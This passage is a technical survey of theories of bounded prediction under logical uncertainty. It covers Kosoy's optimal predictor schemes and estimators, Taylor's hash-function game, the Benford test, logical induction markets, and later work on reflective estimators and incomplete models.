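The November post contains a few apparent slips. It defines f(x) as the joint probability that the output begins with x and continues with the given bit, but the sampler and the proof need the conditional probability of that bit given x. It divides the sum of j² squared errors by jk, probably a leftover from *Predictor schemes with logarithmic advice*, which used jk tests. *Optimal predictors for global probability measures* describes the same search with the correct divisor, j². Dividing by jk would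 not change which program is selected. Corollary 1 allows sampler errors in Δ²ll, although Theorem 1 requires Δ²sqp. The proof also relies on a lemma that Kosoy had stated in September with Δ²avg in its conclusion, where she evidently meant Δ²ll. The result for the mixture still holds with all of these corrections.

### From the mixture to a single source

Theorem 1 is weaker than Solomonoff's guarantee, which covers every computable source separately. Theorem 1 covers only data drawn from the whole mixture, so a predictor could satisfy it while doing badly on one particular source, if it did well enough on the others.

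Kosoy states the missing step as a "Claim". Let M be a machine that uses coin tosses to print an infinite sequence, taking at most quasi-polynomial time to print the k-th bit. Predicting M's next bit is itself a distributional estimation problem. The Claim is that this problem reduces to the one for the mixture by a reduction that maps each history x to itself. She calls the Claim "likely to be a theorem" but says that she had not worked out the details of the proof. Corollary 2, which relies on the Claim, is that Λ is also an optimal predictor scheme for every such M, but with respect to the larger error space Δ²avg.

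An ordinary reduction, which translates each question into another with the same answer, is not enough to preserve optimality. Kosoy and Appel show this with the hard-core bit. Replacing x by g(x) leaves the answer unchanged, but the estimate 1/2 is optimal for the new question and far from optimal for the original. Kosoy therefore uses "pseudo-invertible" reductions, which allow a typical original question to be recovered efficiently from the translated one. *Stability of optimal predictor schemes under a broader class of reductions* proves that these reductions, and some more general ones, preserve optimality.

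In the Claim each question stays the same, so going back is trivial. The two harder conditions that remain are that, on data from M, the mixture's probability for the next bit must be close to M's own, and that there must be an efficient way to estimate how much more likely x is under M than under the mixture.

To see why the ratio matters, suppose that M makes up a thousandth of the mixture, and that a rival Q beats Λ by 0.1 on data from M but does enough worse on everything else that it is no better on the mixture. Q alone does not contradict Theorem 1. But if you could recognise the histories that probably came from M, you could use Q on those and Λ on the rest. The combined predictor would beat Λ on the mixture by roughly 0.0001, and this gap would contradict the theorem because it doesn't shrink as k grows. The argument fails without an efficient way to recognise such histories.

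There are good reasons to expect the Claim to be true. In ordinary Solomonoff induction, the mixture's forecasts converge to those of any source that has positive weight. The ratio should converge too, because under a single fixed mixture its expected next value always equals its present value, and it never exceeds 1 divided by M's weight. Its value on a short opening stretch of x, which one could compute by brute force, would then be close to its value on the whole of x. But Kosoy's mixture changes with k, because the distribution of n does, so a proof would have to show that the argument still holds despite these changes.

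No proof seems to have appeared since, but Kosoy and Appel provide a general tool for the second condition. They define one family of distributions as dominating another if an efficient, bounded weighting turns the first into the second, up to a negligible error. They prove that an optimal estimator for the first is then optimal for the second. Applying this here would still require showing that the mixture dominates each M and that the next-bit probabilities agree.

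### The answer to Taylor

Kosoy ends by replying to Taylor's hash-function game from *A problem with resource bounded Solomonoff induction and unpredictable environments*. Taylor's hypotheses predicted each bit from the bits before it, so predicting s2 after s1 required reversing the hash.

The programs in Kosoy's prior only have to print data. One of them can toss coins to choose s2, compute s1 = h(s2) nine times out of ten, and print s1 first. It keeps s2 in memory to print later, so it never has to invert h. The mixture therefore includes a fast program that follows the true rules of the game.

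Λ can also estimate any efficiently computable function of several future bits, so the agent can use it to estimate the expected reward directly, given the history, s1 and a possible action. The sampler runs random programs past s2 to the reward and uses that reward as the sample answer. If the hash never gives two strings the same output, the probability that action 1 yields the reward is almost exactly 0.9 for every s1, and a trivial program can output 0.9. Since optimal estimates are essentially unique, Λ's estimate should approach 0.9, and the agent should choose action 1.

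This gives a more formal version of the readers' suggestion to predict the reward first. It also deals with Taylor's worry about scoring hypotheses when the probability they give to the data is hard to compute. Λ scores predictors by their squared errors on simulated histories, so it never computes that probability.

The answer still depends on the unproved Claim. Theorem 1 by itself guarantees good predictions only on average over the mixture, and Taylor's game is one particular source. Kosoy uses the theorem about reductions to extend the guarantee to that source, but that theorem applies only if the Claim holds.

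Even with the Claim, an agent would need more than the note provides. It has to choose a budget for each round, but the theory's guarantee holds only on average over budgets. Its own actions are also part of the history. Suppose it prefers action 0 and tries action 1 with probability 1/(i + 1) in round i, as in Taylor's example. Histories in which it has just chosen action 1 then become so rare that errors on them hardly affect the mean squared error. Λ could remain optimal while badly underestimating the reward for action 1, so the agent could keep choosing action 0. If it explored at a fixed rate, such as one round in twenty, those histories would keep a constant share of the weight in the mean squared error, and a lasting error on them would no longer be negligible.

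## Logical induction and later work, from 2016

Scott Garrabrant and Jessica Taylor had given examples of what goes wrong when one simply limits the running time of Solomonoff induction. In September 2016, they and three co-authors published a different approach called logical induction, which sets prices on mathematical sentences as if they were shares. Both logical induction and Kosoy's theory build on a test that Garrabrant had proposed with other co-authors a year earlier.

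### The Benford test

Garrabrant, Bhaskar and colleagues (2015), in *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and The Benford Test*, ask how likely it is that the first digit of 3↑ⁿ3 is a 1. The n arrows stand for repeated powers. With one arrow the number is 3³ = 27, with two it is 3^27, or about 7.6 trillion, and with three it is a tower of about 7.6 trillion threes, each the exponent of the one below. Probably no one will ever know the first digit of the last number. But all these numbers are powers of 3, and about 30.1% of powers of 3 begin with a 1, a pattern called Benford's law. A method passes the test if the probability it gives to a first digit of 1 approaches 30.1% as n grows.

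A program could pass by storing the number 0.301, so the paper also defines a general test. It covers any easily recognised set of sentences whose truth values look like tosses of a biased coin, even among the sentences that a program picks out. Among the first m sentences that a program of L bits selects, the share of true ones may differ from the coin's bias by at most a constant times L√(log log m)/√m, a limit that a real coin would stay within.

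Garrabrant and colleagues give an algorithm that passes the Benford test. For each candidate probability, it checks whether some short program picks out a narrower group of similar sentences whose share of true sentences clearly differs from that probability. It then outputs the candidate that has the weakest evidence against it.

Kosoy's optimal predictor schemes pass a version of this test, but that version needs many possible questions of each size k. The original test has only one question for each n, so a single bit of advice could record the right answer. An optimal scheme with advice would have to do about as well as a predictor that outputs that bit, so it would assign a probability close to 0 or 1, not 30.1%.

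### The estimator paper and its negative results

In August 2016 Kosoy set out her theory in a paper and renamed its central object an "optimal polynomial-time estimator". Alexander Appel co-authored the June 2019 version.

Kosoy and Appel say they did not try to assign probabilities to all mathematical sentences because it is much less clear what a probability would mean when a bet on the sentence might never be settled. You can settle a bet on whether 7614829 is prime in a predictable amount of time. A bet that no odd number is perfect (equal to the sum of its smaller divisors) might never be settled, because no finite search can confirm it and there may be no proof. The usual axioms neither prove nor refute the continuum hypothesis, a statement about the sizes of infinite sets.

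The paper also connects the search procedure Λ to agnostic PAC learning, a standard framework in machine learning. In this framework, a learner receives examples with their answers and must do nearly as well as the best rule in some fixed class, without assuming that any rule in the class is correct. For Λ, the rules are short programs and the examples come from the sampler. Λ chooses the program with the lowest average error on the examples, which is the framework's usual method, empirical risk minimisation.

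This method requires a sampler, and Kosoy and Appel show that some problems have no optimal estimator without advice. Kosoy had already shown this for an uncomputable problem in the halting example, and the new result covers many computable ones. Suppose the answer to every question of size k is 1 if k belongs to some set L and 0 otherwise. As in the halting example, an optimal estimator without advice would have to be nearly always right.

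You could then use the estimator to decide whether k belongs to L. You would generate a question of size k, pick a random budget below a quasi-polynomial limit, run the estimator with that budget and round its answer. The budget has to be random because the estimator may fail at any particular budget. The result is right with probability at least 2/3. So if no randomised algorithm can decide L in quasi-polynomial time, and the questions can be generated efficiently, the problem has no optimal estimator without advice.

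Kosoy and Appel construct a problem to which every NP problem with efficiently generated questions reduces. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems whose "yes" answers have short, easily checked proofs. The constructed problem has an optimal estimator with advice of logarithmic length and probably none without advice. They do not know whether a fixed number of advice bits would be enough.

### How logical induction works

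In *Logical Induction* (2016), Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues assign a price between $0 and $1 to every sentence of a formal language and revise the prices each day. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 50 cents means a probability of 50%. A theorem prover also adds to a list of proved sentences over time. On day n, the list might contain every theorem about whole numbers with a proof of at most n characters.

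A trader is a program that computes its orders for day n in time polynomial in n. Each day, its holdings have a value under every assignment of true or false to sentences that is consistent with the prover's list so far. The trader exploits the market if, over all days and all these assignments, its possible losses are bounded but its possible gains are unbounded. A market is a logical inductor if no such trader exploits it.

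Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents and a trader buys one share every day. Once the prover lists the sentence, each share is worth $1. The trader then gains 50 cents a day forever, having risked only what it spent before the proof.

A trader can also profit from sentences that the prover never proves or disproves. Suppose "A or B" is provable but neither A nor B is, and A costs 20 cents and B costs 30 cents. Ten shares of each cost $5 in total, and are together worth at least $10 once the prover proves "A or B".

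The prices have to reflect any pattern that an efficient trader could otherwise exploit. For example, a very slow program might always output 0, 1 or 2, even though no general proof of this exists. The price on day n of "the output for input n is 0, 1 or 2" still approaches $1 as n grows, even if the prover needs far longer than n days to confirm it.

Such prices are hard to set because they depend on the traders' orders, which in turn depend on the prices. Garrabrant and colleagues require the orders to change continuously as prices change. So if a trader would buy a share at 70 cents and sell it at 90, it does neither at some price in between.

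To price many sentences at once, the algorithm relies on Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, by which every continuous map from a cube to itself leaves at least one point unchanged. The map raises each price by the number of shares the trader would buy, or lowers it by the number it would sell, and keeps the result between $0 and $1. If the map leaves the prices unchanged, the trader is buying only at $1 and selling only at $0, so it can't gain. The algorithm tries lists of fractions as prices until it finds one that limits the trader's possible gain on day n to 2^(−n) dollars, so the total gain over all days stays below $1.

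These prices stop only a single trader from exploiting the market, so the algorithm combines all the polynomial-time traders into one fund. It numbers the traders and adds one each day. The fund includes a version of trader k for every budget of b dollars, with weight 2^(−k−b), and scales down any order that could exceed the budget. If some trader could exploit the market, its part of the fund would have unlimited possible gains, while the other parts could lose at most $2 in total. The fund would then exploit the market too, which the prices prevent.

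The same construction contains a form of Solomonoff induction. The language is extended with symbols b₁, b₂ and so on, which represent bits of data and don't appear in the axioms. The price of the sentence "the data begin with x" then converges to more than a fixed multiple of M(x), the prior probability that Solomonoff induction gives to x. If these limiting prices were available, they would predict a sequence of data about as well as Solomonoff induction or better. The theorem doesn't bound how far the prices are from their limits on any given day, so it doesn't provide a predictor with limited computing time.

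### The two theories compared

*Logical Induction* does not mention Kosoy's theory in its survey of earlier work. Kosoy and Appel thank Garrabrant for discussions and cite the Benford paper, but they do not cite logical induction. A comparison of the two theories therefore has to start from their definitions.

The sentence "the digit of π at position 10ⁿ is a 7" is easy to write down, but no known method finds the digit in time polynomial in n. If no efficient trader can pick out positions where 7s are more or less common than usual, a logical inductor's price for the sentence on day n approaches 10 cents. If the price stayed at 20 cents, a trader could repeatedly sell a share in the current day's sentence, waiting for the prover to settle the digit before selling again. It would receive 20 cents each time and pay out $1 one time in ten, for an average gain of 10 cents a sale.

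The gains would have no limit but could take a very long time to arrive. If proving the digit for a bet made on day n takes about 10ⁿ characters, the prover settles a bet made on day 6 around day 1,000,000, and the next one around day 10^(1,000,000).

A natural version of the problem for Kosoy's theory draws a position at random from the k-digit numbers. If no efficient algorithm can predict which positions hold a 7, the optimal estimate is again 10%, with a mean squared error of 0.09. But Λ cannot learn this figure by testing, because it would need random positions together with their digits, and no one knows how to produce these efficiently. A logical inductor can use digits that the prover supplies later, whereas Λ needs its examples before it answers. When a sampler exists, as for the hard-core bit, Λ can generate all the examples it needs at once.

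If the only position of size k is 10^k, the same difficulty arises as in the Benford test. One bit of advice records the answer. Without advice, no optimal estimator exists unless a randomised algorithm can find these digits in quasi-polynomial time. Logical induction is better suited to a single sequence of hard questions, and Kosoy's theory to questions drawn from a distribution.

The guarantees differ in the same way. The price of the π sentence must stay close to 10 cents after some day, but an optimal estimator may be badly wrong about particular questions if they are rare enough. Averaging over many questions also has an advantage. Suppose one distant digit of π decides the next ten sentences in a sequence, another the next hundred, and another the next thousand, with each sentence true if its digit is even. A price of 50 cents is sensible for every sentence, but if the thousand are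 all true, the average price will be far below the share of true sentences so far. For such sequences, Garrabrant and colleagues can prove only that the average price comes close to that share again and again, not that it stays close.

Neither logical induction nor the theory of optimal predictor schemes guarantees anything about a single day or budget. A logical inductor is still a logical inductor if all its prices on day 23 are changed to zero, and an optimal predictor scheme can fail completely at one budget and still be optimal.

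The running times are harder to reconcile. A logical inductor only has to avoid being exploited by polynomial-time traders, but the algorithm simulates a growing number of them and finds prices by brute-force search. Garrabrant and colleagues give no bound on its running time and call it "ultimately impractical". They also prove that no computable function gives, for every theorem, a time after which its price stays close to $1. Λ runs in polynomial time and competes with other polynomial-time predictors. It is also far too slow to use, but its guarantee is closer to what one would want from bounded Solomonoff induction, because Λ and the predictors it competes with have comparable computational limits.

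Logical induction deals more directly with self-reference. Consider a sentence that is true exactly when its own price on day n is below 80 cents. Traders should buy if the price is below 80 cents, since the sentence is then true, and sell otherwise. A logical inductor's price approaches 80 cents so closely that efficient traders can't exploit which side it falls on. This question cannot arise in Kosoy's basic theory, because the function f is fixed in advance and does not depend on the estimates.

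### Reflective estimators and incomplete models

Kosoy and Appel report an extension that allows such dependence, although they left the details out of their paper. In a reflective system, several estimators each estimate a function that may depend on the others' estimates or on their own. This happens in a game where each player's best move depends on what the other is likely to do. Suppose two players each choose which side of a coin to show, and one wins if the sides match while the other wins if they differ. If both could predict each other's choices with certainty, one of them would always want to change. The contradiction disappears if each player shows heads half the time and both estimate the chance at 50%.

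The proof uses a generalisation of Brouwer's theorem that requires any mixture of two candidate solutions to be a candidate as well, so the advice has to be random. Kosoy and Appel compare the result to reflective oracles, which Taylor helped develop in 2015. A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult it, and it answers at random where a definite answer would lead to a contradiction. Reflective oracles are used to model agents with unlimited computing power, and reflective estimators could do the same for agents with limited power.

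Kosoy also adapted the market from logical induction in *Forecasting using incomplete models* (2017), replacing the mathematical sentences with a sequence of observations, which may be random, and the traders with gamblers who bet on what comes next. An incomplete model describes some features of the data and leaves the rest open. For instance, it might specify that every second bit repeats the bit before it, but not how the other bits arise. Formally, an incomplete model is a convex set of probability distributions, meaning that any mixture of two distributions in the set is also in the set.

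For any finite or infinite list of incomplete models, Kosoy constructs a forecaster whose predictions converge, with probability 1, to agree with every model on the list that is true of the data. Each model has gamblers whose bets are profitable if the model is true. The forecaster sets its predictions so that the gamblers together make no net profit, which limits what each can win. If the forecasts kept violating a true model, its gamblers would win without limit.

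The theorem is relevant to Taylor's hash-function game. An incomplete model could predict that action 1 earns the reward 90% of the time, whatever s1 is, and make no prediction about s2. If this model is on the list, the forecasts must come to agree with it, even though other models describe the hash function in detail. The agent could then estimate the reward well without a complete model. But Kosoy leaves limits on computing time out of the analysis, and notes that a forecaster always needs more computation than any of the complete models it learns from.

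Few researchers seem to have worked on optimal estimators themselves since 2019. The closest recent result is in *Learning with Simulators* (Voitovych, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Its distribution over efficiently simulated processes resembles Kosoy's mixture of random programs with limited running times. Complete histories are easy to sample from the paper's distribution, but a given history is hard to continue if one-way functions exist.

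The same obstacle should apply to Kosoy's mixture. Anyone who could accurately estimate the probability of each next bit could sample a continuation one bit at a time, and thereby invert a one-way function. Λ avoids part of the problem by sampling only complete histories and using them to test predictors. Its estimates can then be as good as those of any efficient predictor, up to a negligible error, and still be far from the mixture's true probabilities.
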